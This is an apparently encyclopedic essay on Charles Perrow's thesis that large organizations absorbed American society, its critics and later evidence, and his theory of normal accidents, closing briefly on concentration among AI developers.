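# Charles Perrow's "society of organizations" and the concentration of power through AI

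## Perrow's 1991 argument that large organizations absorbed society

Charles Perrow (1925–2019) was an American sociologist who spent most of his career at Stony Brook and Yale, studying how large organizations affect the societies around them. His best-known book, *Normal Accidents* (1984), explains why complex technologies fail. From 1979 he also worked on a broader claim that large organizations in the United States had, since about 1820, taken over much of what families, neighbourhoods, churches and small businesses used to do, and had gained power over people in the process. The claim is relevant to AI because it describes how companies can gain power over a population through ordinary business decisions.

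A short version of the argument, *A society of organizations* (1989), came out of a sociology congress in Zürich. Perrow's full statement, *A society of organizations* (1991), appeared in the journal *Theory and Society* and set out the history and the causes. A Spanish journal printed a translation, *Una sociedad de organizaciones* (1992). The management writer Peter Drucker used almost the same phrase in the title of a 1992 article, "The New Society of Organizations", but he thought better of organizations than Perrow did. In a statement from that year, reproduced in CIAM's *Peter Drucker on Social Ecology, Balancing Change and Continuity*, he described organization as an "instrument of human achievement, human growth and human fulfillment".

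Perrow admitted that his approach was imperialist. He wanted to treat large organizations as the cause of politics, social class, the economy, technology, religion and the family, and for the most part he exempted only demography and anthropology. He argued that scholars in every field should push their own explanation too far, because only then can anyone see where it stops working. The thesis is therefore deliberately overstated, and it's fairer to ask how much of it is true than whether all of it is.

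### What absorption means

Absorption is Perrow's word for large organizations taking over activities that small, fairly autonomous groups and organizations once performed. It takes three forms.

The clearest example is the large employer. A person who works for a big company or a school district may find friends or a spouse there, and may also get medical care, advice, sports facilities, training, meals and a pension. Relatives, neighbours and small local organizations once supplied most of these things, or people arranged them for themselves. Perrow counted franchises and subsidiaries as part of the large employer because they have little say over what they provide.

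A satellite is a nominally independent small organization that depends on one or a few large ones to survive. For example, a caterer, clinic or travel agency that depends on a single big company is not on its payroll, but the company in effect sets its policy. Another form of absorption involves the local branches of national non-profit bodies, such as the Red Cross, the American Civil Liberties Union, the political parties and the religious denominations. These branches are absorbed to the extent that the head office controls what they do. Perrow thought this form was weaker than the other two, since local chapters sometimes keep their independence and new groups form outside the national body.

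The number of organizations can therefore rise while absorption continues. Large organizations create problems, people found new organizations to deal with those problems, and many of these new organizations are satellites. This makes the thesis harder to test, because judging whether a growing number of small firms counts against it requires knowing how many customers each firm has.

### How wage dependence and externalities prepared the way

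Before organizations could absorb so much of life, most people had to become dependent on wages, with no way to live except by working for someone else for money. Perrow put the wage-dependent share of the population at about 20 percent in 1820 and 80 to 90 percent in 1950. Elsewhere in the article he gives 65 percent of the workforce at the start of the twentieth century and 80 percent in 1950. The two series have different bases, and he cites no source for either, so they are rough magnitudes at best. *The American Promise*, a history textbook, also shows an increase in wage work, with the number of industrial wageworkers in the United States rising from 5.3 million in 1860 to 17.4 million in 1900.

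In 1820 even a person who worked for wages part of the year could hunt, fish, farm a little and cut wood, and so could turn an employer down. Perrow noted in a footnote that his account leaves out slavery. The omission makes the early republic look more independent than it was. The first New England textile mills hired farmers' daughters, then farmers who had lost their livelihood as agriculture moved west, and then immigrants from the poorer parts of Europe. Some mills kept blacklists so that workers who left one mill could not get hired at another. Americans called this dependence on wages "wage slavery" until the last quarter of the century.

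Perrow borrowed a comparison from the sociologist Lewis Coser, who had noticed that some monarchs chose slaves, eunuchs or members of despised minorities as their chief officials. These officials had no life outside the court, so they had to be loyal. Perrow thought wage dependence put most citizens in the same position. It also ended an older obligation, since farmers and master craftsmen had owed their workers some help, however little, in sickness or a bad season, but a mill owner owed nothing to a worker he dismissed.

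The second cause concerns externalities, which are costs that a business's prices leave out and that people other than its owners bear. Perrow asked his readers to imagine a big factory that sells its goods a little more cheaply than small works scattered around the same city. The factory's prices leave out the costs of public transport for its workers, of disease and crime in the crowded streets around it, and of cleaning those streets. If the owner had to repay the city for these costs, the small works' goods might be cheaper, and shoppers would buy from them. Perrow offered no calculation to show that this would have happened in any actual industry.

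Well-meaning owners could not easily fix the problem alone. A manufacturer who wanted to offer steady employment would have to hold back from expanding in a boom and keep idle workers on through a slump, making less money in both than a rival who hired and fired. Perrow gives the example of a New England textile company, though he admits he had lost the reference for it. Its directors resolved not to repeat the slums of Manchester and built dormitories for the young women and children they employed. As the business grew, the company stopped providing such comforts at its new mills and later withdrew them at the old ones.

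A body outside the firm had to intervene, and Perrow thought the United States differed from Europe in this respect. Germany passed social welfare laws early, whereas Americans had deliberately kept their central government weak, which left owners freer to pass costs on.

The harms soon outgrew the extended families, churches, craft associations, informal groups of neighbours and town governments that had handled smaller problems of the same kind. So reformers and officials founded or enlarged prisons, asylums, hospitals, public health departments and sewage works, funded by taxpayers who included the people originally harmed. Most of these new organizations were also large and centralized. After 1900 consolidated school districts replaced more local control, and in welfare offices a person in need became a "case" or got no help. Unions and government agencies, which were supposed to restrain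 business, took on the same form. Perrow called the older groups paternalistic and sometimes stifling, and claimed only that they had been adequate to the problems of their day.

### Industrial bureaucracy and the inside contractor

Wage dependence brought people into factories, but getting predictable work from them also required what Perrow called industrial bureaucracy. This form of organization began in factories and is centralized, hierarchical, formalized, standardized and specialized.

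Each of these features added to the owner's control. Under the older putting-out system, merchants sent materials to households and collected finished goods, which relied on bargaining and some trust. Moving the work into one building let one person direct it. Because production was complex, that person needed a hierarchy of foremen. Superiors could learn from written procedures how subordinates did their jobs, and so how to change them. Standard tasks were easier to learn, which made any one worker easier to replace. Once managers had divided the tasks finely, they could pay workers at each skill level the least they would accept. Even a fast-food outlet with five employees can be thoroughly bureaucratic if the parent company writes the rules.

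Perrow called the result unobtrusive control, meaning control through rules, procedures, machines and training, with few direct orders. He regarded a machine as a bundle of rules in physical form. He also argued that owners first gathered workers into factories to watch them and keep them working long hours, and only later brought in large machines to exploit the arrangement. Some economic historians argue that powered machinery came first, because without it factories could not have competed with dispersed production, which was cheaper.

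Organizations cannot write a rulebook for managers and professionals such as surgeons or corporate lawyers. Perrow described how organizations instead use control of premises, shaping the assumptions from which these people reason and then leaving the decisions to them. Much of this control comes from university training, and the rest from high pay and status. He considered it the most complete form of unobtrusive control, because the people subject to it experience only their own judgement.

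Perrow's best evidence that bureaucracy is a means of control is inside contracting, a system that owners gave up. For most of the nineteenth century, makers of guns, sewing machines and other advanced goods relied on it. The owner provided the building, materials, power and heavy machinery. Each year, the contractor agreed to deliver a certain number of triggers or rifle stocks of a set quality by a set date. He hired, paid, directed and dismissed his own crew of up to a hundred people as he saw fit. If he found a faster method, he kept the gain for the rest of that year's contract.

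*The Inside Contract System* (1952) describes how contracting worked at the Winchester rifle company. By 1880 a separate contractor ran each stage of making a gun barrel, from forging and drilling to the final colouring of the metal. In 1881 contractors' crews made up 48 percent of the people in the gun shop, and the contractors and their employees received 57 percent of its payroll. One contractor, Tilton, averaged $10,380 a year from 1881 to 1893, more than any company official except the president. Contractors also had standing in the town, partly because they could give jobs to friends, relatives and neighbours.

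Perrow thought the system unusually efficient, since contractors kept innovating and the owner had to supervise only them. But it broke almost every rule of industrial bureaucracy. The hierarchy stopped at the contractor, the owner had no say over methods or pay, and the workers were loyal to the contractor who had hired them. In Perrow's opinion, the system ended because owners could take the contractors' profits by turning them into salaried foremen, and because crews who lived near their contractor and shared his religion or origins were too ready to stick together.

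The Winchester evidence supports part of this. When the company replaced contractors with its own foremen, costs rose in almost every case. The superintendent admitted he was surprised, but said management was content because "the Company had better control of the job". But management had expected costs to fall and had planned on that basis, so the search for efficiency did drive the decision. Labour solidarity explains little at this plant. Around 1900 Winchester dealt with a union threat by firing six machinists, and *The Inside Contract System* finds no sign of strong union feeling there. Perrow dates the disappearance of inside contracting to the end of the nineteenth century, but Colt, Remington and Singer still used it in 1910.

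A rival explanation is that contractors exploited their crews. Perrow dismissed it as thinly supported and suspected that ties of neighbourhood and religion restrained most contractors. But Colt at one point set minimum wages that its contractors had to pay, which is hard to explain if they all paid decently.

### Was the giant firm simply more efficient?

Most scholars of the subject would have told this history differently. The business historian Alfred Chandler, in *The Visible Hand* (1977), and the economist Oliver Williamson, in books of 1975 and 1985, both explained the modern corporation by its efficiency. Langlois (2025), in *Business History as Institutional History*, explains what each meant by efficiency.

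Chandler argued that large firms arose where goods had to move through production quickly and in great volume. An oil refinery, for example, is expensive and makes money only if it runs near full capacity. Keeping it there requires managers who can coordinate supply, production and distribution, and a firm that built such a team early could gain a lasting advantage over its rivals.

Williamson argued that a buyer and a supplier cannot write a contract that covers every future event. If the supplier has bought equipment that is useful only to this buyer, the buyer can later demand better terms. A supplier who foresees this may not buy the equipment. Putting both businesses under one owner lets managers settle such matters as they come up. Williamson called the trouble and expense of dealing across a market "transaction costs," and he expected firms to take an activity in-house when doing so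 lowered them.

Perrow objected that Chandler and Williamson took survival, growth and profit as proof of efficiency and ignored externalities. A firm can also grow rich by dumping costs on its town, underpaying workers, bribing officials, manipulating its shares or joining a cartel, all of which were common at the time. Chandler and Williamson knew about these abuses but thought them secondary, while Perrow thought them central. He admitted with some embarrassment that the first edition of his own textbook, *Complex Organizations*, had accepted the efficiency account.

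Much of Perrow's evidence concerns wages, and it suggests that firms cut pay even when profits were high. In 1882 a mill in Lawrence, Massachusetts, cut daily pay from 85 to 67 cents and provoked a strike. Its dividends averaged about 20 percent a year over nineteen years, and Perrow presumed that they were about as high when the cut came. At eleven mills in nearby Lowell, dividends rose from 4.5 to 12.5 percent over 1844 and 1845. About the same time, the mills tightened their rules so that anyone who left one mill before serving twelve months could not get work at the others. A manager in Holyoke who found his workers sluggish after breakfast tried having them work without it, and they produced 3,000 more yards of cloth a week.

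Perrow made a similar argument about safety. At one Carnegie steel plant, almost a quarter of the newly arrived immigrant workers were injured or killed each year between 1907 and 1910. Lawsuits finally pushed a few companies to start safety programmes, which cut accidents by 50 to 75 percent with little effort or expense. Employers had let the injuries happen because workers and their families bore most of the cost. Workers' compensation laws later set payments well below court awards and spread the expense over all employers, which Perrow thought gave any single firm little reason to be careful.

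These figures undermine the idea that hard times made harsh treatment necessary. They are weaker evidence against Chandler. The Lawrence wage cut shows who was able to keep the mill's earnings, but a small workshop might still have made the same cloth at a higher cost, even after counting every externality. An economist could add that wages follow the supply of labour, so even a profitable employer will cut them whenever enough people are looking for work. Perrow could readily accept this, since it is close to what he meant by wage dependence.

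Perrow also treated his two opponents, Chandler and Williamson, as more alike than they were. Langlois shows that Chandler came to doubt that transaction costs explained why firms kept diversifying, and looked instead to the managerial skills they had built up and wanted to use. Perrow grouped Williamson with the admirers of capitalist progress, but Williamson criticized Chandler for neglecting the limits of management and warned that "internalization should not be mistaken for a cost panacea".

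The survival of other ways of organizing industry is better evidence for Perrow's argument. In parts of Europe, networks of small firms and producers' cooperatives survived the spread of mass production, and by the 1980s some scholars credited them with remarkable regional booms. If small firms could prosper there, the giant corporation was at least not the only workable outcome. Perrow attributed its success in America to a weak state, plentiful resources and looser community ties. He noted that history could also have gone the other way, towards the minute control of labour that Lenin's Soviet Union adopted from the American engineer Frederick Taylor.

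### Company towns and the small-firm network

Perrow denied that elites had planned any of this. The process took more than a century, and the motives at each step were ordinary: to avoid ruinous competition, keep workers fit for work, take over the contractors' profits, or calm a town that was complaining about the mill. Bureaucracy solved these problems, and it also gave owners a degree of control over society that they had not foreseen. Perrow was not entirely consistent, however. In explaining why industries consolidated, he remarked that elites would not favour many small firms because they did not want to become lesser elites, which sounds much more deliberate.

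Perrow's account of company towns shows how absorption could happen without a plan. Employers supplied the houses, shops, schools, churches and recreation because they needed to attract and keep workers. He observed that company towns flourished when labour was scarce and that employers abandoned them when it was plentiful. Corporate welfare programmes likewise vanished at the first signs of a surplus of workers.

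Perrow saw the modern benefits package as the successor to the company town. By his figure, more than 45 percent of spending on labour went on fringe benefits. Employees could not freely choose many of these benefits and lost them if they did not use them. The benefits he listed ranged from medical care and tax advice to sex therapy, funeral services and, for the very lucky, a nursery. Employees welcomed these benefits and often asked for them. Perrow did not object to the services themselves, but to providing them as a condition of employment when a country so rich could have made them a right of citizenship. He also objected that each one moved another choice out of the family or neighbourhood and into the job.

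Perrow's alternative was the small-firm network, in which many small firms each have several customers and suppliers. Having several customers keeps a firm from becoming a satellite of one buyer. A parts maker with six buyers, for example, can refuse terms that it would have to accept from its only buyer.

Perrow thought that most large organizations could be split into smaller ones along their existing internal divisions. Different firms could handle extracting materials, processing them, assembling the product and selling it. Accounting, legal work, advertising and research could go to outside firms, which could be small because their clients would be small. Child care, counselling and recreation could return to local groups and families. Regulators would let a firm grow only as large as real economies of scale required. He expected a network of small firms to spread wealth more widely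 and to replace some of the command inside big firms with trust between small ones.

The scheme would need a good deal of support. Perrow wanted strong local and national regulation to stop small firms from exploiting workers or polluting, and to take into account the interests of future generations. He also wanted trade associations and unions to control prices and wages across an industry or region. An antitrust lawyer would call that a cartel, and Perrow himself listed cartels among the ways big business made money without being efficient, but he did not address this difficulty in the article. He granted that the scheme would be hard to establish and sure to cause controversy. He ended by saying he hoped to document the whole argument in a book, which became *Organizing America* eleven years later.

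## Organizing America and its critics since 2002

In 1800 no organization in the United States had as many as 500 employees. Two centuries later, organizations that large employed over half of the country's workers. In *Organizing America*, Perrow (2002) traced how this happened. According to Perrow, the country had what it needed to develop an economy of well-regulated, medium-sized firms serving their own regions instead, and many citizens at the time argued for one.

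The 1991 article set out the causes of absorption in general terms. *Organizing America* concentrates on nineteenth-century corporate law, textile mills and railroads, where Perrow could show what people chose and what they rejected.

Perrow distinguished concentration from density, the number of organizations in a society. A town with fifty workshops and one mill has many organizations, but concentration is high if the mill employs most of the town. In his account, power grows with concentration and extends beyond the workplace. A large corporation directs its employees, but it also affects the surroundings and buying habits of whole communities and influences legislation.

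Perrow ranked organizations above the causes that other scholars preferred. He gave technology less weight because owners choose machines to suit the kind of firm they want to run. He thought culture and organizations shape each other, but he put more emphasis on how organizations affect culture. Capitalism is harder to set aside, since the search for profit drove most of this history. But small and large mills were equally capitalist, so capitalism alone can't explain why American business took the form it did. Bureaucracy also spread to government and non-profit bodies, which have no shareholders.

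### How corporations escaped public control

Early Americans feared corporations, and a business did not have to be one, since partners or a family could own it. As late as 1890 the main American stock markets listed fewer than a dozen manufacturers, as the University of Michigan sociologist Gerald Davis noted in *After the corporation* (2013), and even Carnegie Steel was a partnership.

Perrow argued that courts, and legislators with business ties, removed public controls on corporations over the nineteenth century. New laws made it easier to incorporate, and limited liability freed shareholders from responsibility for a company's debts. In the *Dartmouth College* case of 1819, the Supreme Court stopped states from rewriting charters they had granted, which Perrow took to place chartered corporations above state law. Lawyers did much of this work, and Perrow titled his section on them "The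 Shock Troops of Capitalism".

The columnist Robert J. Samuelson rejected most of this in a hostile review of *Organizing America* in *The Wilson Quarterly*. He pointed out that the *Dartmouth* ruling only applied the Constitution's protection of contracts to charters, and that limited liability attracted capital and encouraged people to take risks. Samuelson is right that the ruling did not put corporations above the law. Still, a state that cannot revise a charter has lost some power to the company that holds it. Limited liability can also leave creditors, and sometimes people the company has injured, with losses that the owners would otherwise bear. In Perrow's terms, those losses are an externality, regardless of how limited liability affects investment.

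The corporate form then took over manufacturing quickly. Perrow dated its victory to 1898–1903, when corporations came to hold more than half the book value of all manufacturing capital, according to Best's (2003) review of *Organizing America*. Most of the new giants formed through mergers of firms in the same industry. US Steel, founded in 1901, combined nearly every major steel producer in the country. This partly supports Perrow against Chandler's efficiency account, because merging rivals ends competition between them immediately, whether or not it lowers their costs. The support is only partial because some mergers may also have lowered costs.

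### Large mills, small mills and railroads

American textile makers tried two ways of organizing the industry. In New England, investors such as the Boston Associates, who built the mills at Lowell, set up corporations with hundreds or thousands of workers to make inexpensive cloth. Perrow described a benign phase at Lowell followed by an exploitive one. In Philadelphia, families and partnerships ran smaller firms that made specialized goods in small batches. Perrow found that these firms made good profits, employed more skilled workers and generally treated them better. He concluded that the large mill was one of several workable choices open to the Boston investors.

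Philadelphia also provides evidence against Perrow. In the early 1830s mill owners there, including those in the district of Manayunk, met and agreed on uniform work rules, so a worker who disliked the rules at one mill could not escape them by moving to another. Separate owners could control labour together, and splitting up a large firm would not by itself have protected workers.

Samuelson objected that the two groups of mills served different markets. New England's mills made the cheap goods that a mass-consumption society needed, while Philadelphia's sold to choosier customers. This is a serious problem for Perrow, because the profits of a firm making fine or unusual fabrics are little evidence that small firms could have made plain cloth as cheaply.

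Companies turned wealth into political power most openly in the railroad industry. Britain and France kept their railways under public regulation, and Perrow judged both systems efficient. In the United States, railroad companies bribed members of Congress and state legislators for subsidies, and private owners ended up with large, lightly regulated networks. Perrow also asked whether regional railroads could have worked instead of national ones.

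Perrow thought historians had recorded the bribery without treating it as an explanation. The sociologist Frank Dobbin, for example, had traced the differences between the three countries' railway policies to their political cultures, whereas Perrow explained them mainly by the interests of the railroad organizations. Dobbin later reviewed the book in *Review of Charles Perrow, Organizing America* (2004).

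Samuelson doubted that American politicians could have regulated railroads well. States competed fiercely, and Perrow himself described some that tried to reroute tracks to hurt their neighbours. But rivalry between states is also an argument for federal regulation, and the record of legislators who took railroad money is weak evidence of how well honest ones could have regulated. It is more awkward for Perrow that the British and French railways were themselves large organizations. They are evidence that a country can keep big organizations under public control, but not that it can do without them.

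### Can two industries support the whole claim?

The book won the 2003 Max Weber Award. The sociologist Neil Fligstein's review, *Organizing America* (2003), appeared in *Business History Review*. In its commercial summary, also titled *Organizing America*, getAbstract praised the argument but complained that Perrow focused "only on a couple of diminished industries".

Perrow's choice of industries is easier to defend than that complaint suggests. Textiles and railroads were the country's first two big businesses, so they are the right places to look for the origins of the large corporation. But they don't show how small firms would have fared in steel, oil or chemicals. On that question Perrow relied on historians such as Philip Scranton, Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, who had found networks of small firms that innovated and adapted well. Their work makes his alternative plausible for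 goods that change often and sell in small batches, but much less so for oil refining.

Samuelson's main evidence in favor of big companies was the growth of American incomes. In 1870 income per person was $2,445 in 1990 dollars, only slightly above the European average. By 1913 it was $5,301, higher than in Britain and about two-fifths above the European average. Samuelson thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if big companies had not produced this prosperity. The great merger wave came in the last third of that period, but some very large businesses, including the railroads and Carnegie's steelworks, were older, so the timing doesn't prove either Samuelson or Perrow right. The United States also had abundant resources and a huge domestic market, and national averages cannot separate their effects from those of firm size.

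Large firms probably made some goods more cheaply than small ones could have. Perrow's case is stronger on politics. American owners got charters, subsidies and freedom from regulation that their European counterparts often did not, and the needs of production do not explain why companies bribed legislatures.

### Did the society of organizations come apart?

By the end of the book, Perrow had given up on the small-firm network he had proposed in 1991. He thought a wide distribution of wealth and power was no longer possible and that Americans would live with large bureaucracies for the foreseeable future.

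Davis argued that these large bureaucracies were already collapsing. He accepted Perrow's description of the twentieth century, when corporations produced the country's goods, employed its workers and supplied their health care and pensions. After 1980 they also became the main place where households invested their retirement savings. But in the 1980s corporate raiders and other buyers took over nearly one in three Fortune 500 companies and broke many of them up. From the 1990s, firms increasingly paid outside manufacturers and distributors to do work they had once done themselves. Davis called this "Nikefication", after the shoe company, which had nearly $21 billion in revenue but only 38,000 employees worldwide.

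By his figures, the 25 largest corporations employed nearly one in ten American workers in 1970 but less than 6 percent by the time of his 2016 book on the subject, according to the business news site TriplePundit. The number of companies listed on American stock markets fell by more than half after 1997. At the end of 2011, Google, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon together had 317,792 employees worldwide, fewer than the grocery chain Kroger had in the United States. In *Organizational sociology after Nikefication* (2014), he described organizations as "increasingly hollow shells".

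Official counts of employment by firm size do not show a collapse. The table below combines *Private Firms, Establishments, Employment, Annual Payroll and Receipts by Firm Size, 1988-2006* with the newest release, *Advocacy Releases Frequently Asked Questions About Small Businesses 2026* (2026). Both come from the SBA Office of Advocacy, the US government's advocate for small business. The latest figures use 2022 Census data, and the percentages for large firms are calculated from the published totals.

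| Year | Employees of firms with 500 or more workers | Share of private-sector employees | Share of private-sector pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 39.9 million | 45.5% | 51.4% |
| 1998 | 53.1 million | 49.1% | 54.3% |
| 2006 | 59.7 million | 49.8% | 55.6% |
| 2022 | 73.4 million | 54.1% | 61.3% |

According to this series, Perrow's "over half" was slightly too high for private firms when he published it, though it would hold if he was also counting large public employers. It has since become true of private firms alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses different records and finds less change. Its *Small firms accounted for half of net job creation* (2026) reports that the share of private jobs in firms with fewer than 250 employees has stayed slightly less than half since 1993. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Dynamics Statistics Trace Evolution of Job Growth, Employment at U.S. Firms*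 (2022) describes how employment has also moved towards older firms in recent decades. This shift is hard to reconcile with Davis's picture of short-lived companies.

Both sets of figures can be right because they measure different things. Davis counted the largest employers and the companies on the stock market. A company that leaves the stock market may still employ just as many people. Although the top 25 employers lost ground, the number of firms with 500 or more workers rose from 12,824 in 1988 to 18,071 in 2006, and their average size grew from about 3,100 employees to 3,300. Amazon, one of Davis's examples of a technology company with few workers, has since grown to more than a million employees.

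Davis is more persuasive about what large employers do for their workers. In the decades after the Second World War, the biggest employers were mostly manufacturers that kept people for years. By 2013 nine of the twelve largest were retailers, and Davis cited a report that Walmart lost more than half its staff each year. Someone who stays in a job for only a few months is unlikely to get friends, training and a pension from it. Employers had also moved from pensions that guaranteed an income to 401(k) accounts, whose value depends on the stock market.

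This counts against the idea that absorption only increases, but it fits Perrow's account of company towns, which also came and went with the supply of labour. The workers still depended on wages, and in the United States many also depended on an employer for health insurance. Absorption has changed form. Large firms employ a bigger share of private-sector workers than in 1988, and many of these firms provide less for them.

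Contracting out also raises the question of whether the smaller firms that do the work are independent. In an exchange below the 2014 essay, the MIT sociologist Ezra Zuckerman Sivan pointed out to Davis that splitting up a supply chain creates more organizations, and that a contract can be as hierarchical as a job. He suspected that Uber's contracts with its drivers were hierarchical in this way. McDonald's ran only 19 percent of its 33,510 restaurants when Davis wrote, but its franchisees followed its central rules, and Perrow would have counted them as part of the large employer. Vizio, a television company with 196 employees, sold more LCD sets in the United States than Sony did, but it relied on a distribution deal with Costco and on manufacturing in Taiwan. It was a satellite rather than an independent firm if it could not have survived without them.

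Davis's work also challenges Perrow's hope that smaller firms would spread wealth more widely. He found that American income inequality rose as the largest employers shrank relative to the workforce, with a correlation of −0.89. This doesn't prove that smaller firms caused the rise, because unions, taxes and trade changed over the same decades. Perrow had also wanted unions and strong regulation alongside small firms, and the break-up of the conglomerates brought neither. Still, Davis's finding suggests that breaking up big employers without those protections can leave workers worse off.

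Power stayed concentrated even as jobs dispersed. By 2011 the investment manager BlackRock held a stake of at least 5 percent in more than 1,800 American companies, or over 40 percent of all those listed. Some founders kept control of their companies through shares with extra votes. When Davis wrote, Facebook had 4,619 employees and more than a billion users. Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes, which let him buy Instagram for $1 billion without consulting his board.

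## How normal accidents connect to concentrated power, from 1979 to today's AI

In 1979, when Perrow had only just started on the society of organizations, he was asked to write a paper on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident for the presidential commission investigating it. In a footnote to the 1991 article, he recalled explaining the reactor with the ideas about complexity and coupling that he was developing for society. Perrow (2012) remembered it differently in *Getting to Catastrophe*. There he wrote that he quickly decided something other than power was at work in the accident, and that he did not connect the accident with *Organizing America* when he wrote that book.

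By 2012 Perrow thought the connection between accidents and power was simple. Many independent producers spread wealth and power widely, and a system built from separate modules is safer because a failure in one module tends to stay there. Consolidation concentrates wealth and power and makes the system less safe. These claims about power and safety need separate evidence, since showing that large firms are powerful doesn't show that they are accident-prone.

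### Complexity and tight coupling at Three Mile Island

The accident began before dawn on 28 March 1979, with a fault in a cooling circuit outside the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. As Perrow explained in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the indicator in the control room showed only whether a signal had gone to the valve, so it read "closed" while the valve was open.

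Emergency pumps then forced in more water. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, but they could see pressure rising in another vessel and feared that overfilling it would damage the system. So they cut back the pumps, as they had been trained to do, and over half the core melted.

Perrow counted four failures in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001). Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, and three had happened before. They could not cope with the combination because of interactive complexity, in which parts of a system affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. The plant was also tightly coupled, meaning that it had too little slack to stop a failure from spreading. Its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other manufacturers' designs.

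A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled, since nothing holds the water back once the wall gives way, but engineers can understand why it failed. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace an absent teacher and students can take courses in a different order. Nuclear and chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled, which makes them prone to normal accidents, also called system accidents.

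Most accidents are component failures, in which a part, a procedure or a person fails and causes damage in a way that engineers understand. Perrow considered these preventable. He did not count the Bhopal gas leak, the *Challenger* explosion or Chernobyl as normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. In 2012 he also excluded Fukushima, whose owner had admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. By then he called an accident normal only if it happened even though everyone had tried very hard to be safe.

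Three Mile Island barely passes this test. Perrow wrote that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Three backup water pumps had been out of service for two weeks, in violation of federal regulations. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also cut back the emergency water. That plant was running at about 9 percent of capacity, so the core survived. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo about the danger, but the manufacturer did not warn its other customers until after Three Mile Island.

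Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and nobody had a reasonable way to analyse them. He thought trying harder could not prevent such accidents forever. The manufacturer's new instructions partly support his view, because they proved dangerous at another plant a few months later and the industry went back to something closer to the old ones.

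### Panics and crashes as system accidents

In the 1991 article, Perrow brought these ideas back to the study of society. He asked readers to picture the American east coast in 1820, with small organizations scattered around harbours and rivers. Trouble in one place would not spread far. By 1900, large organizations spanned the continent and depended on one another. He suggested that the panic of 1893, a severe financial crisis, could have been an unforeseen interaction among them. Investors then moved money from railroads into manufacturing, which made the merger wave around 1900 possible.

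He offered no evidence for this reading of 1893. The United States also had national panics in 1819 and 1837, when most of its organizations were small, so a national panic does not require large organizations.

The stock market crash of October 1987 is a better example. According to Perrow's summary of the presidential commission's findings, three financial markets were more closely linked than anyone had expected. Computers overloaded or failed, and automated trading programs set off rapid sales that nobody could reverse. Perrow thought these interacting failures probably explained the crash better than the country's trade deficit or poor job creation did.

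Perrow also argued that running tightly coupled networks of organizations requires more control over employees, and he gave this as one reason absorption had sped up since 1950. If he was right, concentration reinforces itself, since large organizations become interdependent and their managers respond to the resulting risks with more control. But he did not show that employers had tightened control for this reason, and cost-cutting could explain the tighter control equally well.

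Later events made Perrow more cautious. Around 1 January 2000, many computers failed because they could not handle the new date, but the failures stayed isolated. In *Accidents, Normal*, he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought, though he also credited the extensive repairs made beforehand. He decided that his theory suited single systems, such as a power plant or part of the financial system, and that loose links between systems could make a society resilient.

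Perrow did not classify the 2008 financial crisis as a normal accident either. Banks had ignored years of warnings because they were making so much money. Complexity made fraud easier, and tight coupling spread the losses. The law had kept ordinary banking apart from riskier investment business since the 1930s, but from 1999 one firm could do both.

### Concentration as a cause of disaster

Perrow's next book, *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), was about how much damage a disaster does once it starts. A leak of poisonous gas becomes a catastrophe only if there is enough gas and the wind carries it towards people who have had no warning. After Bhopal, where between 4,000 and 10,000 people died, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that had the same potential. The other conditions were missing, so none became another Bhopal. Concentration makes those conditions more likely because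 more dangerous material is stored in one place and more people live beside it.

Perrow's remedy was to "shrink the targets". Stockton (2007), in *Book Review*, explained that he wanted fewer people in flood plains and smaller stores of hazardous chemicals. Rail cars carrying 90 tons of chlorine passed through American cities every day, and Perrow estimated that a release could endanger up to seven million people. He wanted smaller shipments and routes that avoided cities. He applied the same reasoning to software, where a single flaw can expose every computer running the same operating system, and called the dominance of Microsoft Windows the main source of the internet's vulnerability.

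Perrow argued that the companies that owned these hazards used campaign donations and lobbying to weaken the rules on them, so concentration made disasters worse and also helped the companies avoid regulation. According to a review in American Scientist, he had so little hope of reforming organizations and regulators that he preferred to limit the damage "by reducing their size". But shrinking chemical companies would take tougher laws than the reforms he had given up on, and he thought Congress was unlikely to pass such laws without changes to how election campaigns were funded.

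Stockton, a security scholar at Stanford, found evidence that Congress was less captive than this. In 2007 both houses voted to let states regulate chemical plants more strictly than the federal government did, although the industry and the Bush administration opposed it. The two houses had not yet agreed on a final text. Stockton suspected that supporters won by presenting the measure as a matter of national security.

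Dispersal can also make work more dangerous. In *Accidents, Normal* Perrow described petrochemical plants that gave their riskiest maintenance jobs to outside contractors, whose workers were inexperienced and poorly trained. The industry's safety statistics left out the contractors' deaths. Splitting up an organization improves safety only if the smaller firms are competent and someone holds them responsible.

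### Can a well-run organization avoid system accidents?

Researchers on high-reliability organizations, including Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte, were more optimistic than Perrow. They studied organizations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, and credited that record to training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a post on the blog Understanding Society, contrasts Perrow with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who examined the same kind of accident with more confidence.

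Perrow's answer relied on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who applied both theories to accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. Sagan found that the high-reliability theory explained them less well. Military units protected their own interests, training was often ineffective, and people drew the wrong lessons from accidents or none at all. Sagan also argued that backup devices can do more harm than good, since each one adds complexity.

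This evidence shows that a powerful organization with every reason to be careful can fail to learn, but not that every organization will. Perrow acknowledged that flying had become much safer and that most industries had found ways to make their systems simpler or looser. His theory is also hard to refute, because a long safe record may only mean that the accident hasn't happened yet.

### Would a few AI developers be safer than many?

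Complex, tightly coupled systems need both centralized and decentralized control. Tight coupling makes failures spread fast, so control has to sit with the people at the top, who alone can see the state of the whole system. But because the systems are complex, small failures interact in ways that only the operators closest to the equipment can make sense of, so those operators need control too. Perrow doubted that an organization could be both centralized and decentralized at once. He found that risky systems usually erred towards centralization, which designers and managers tend to prefer.

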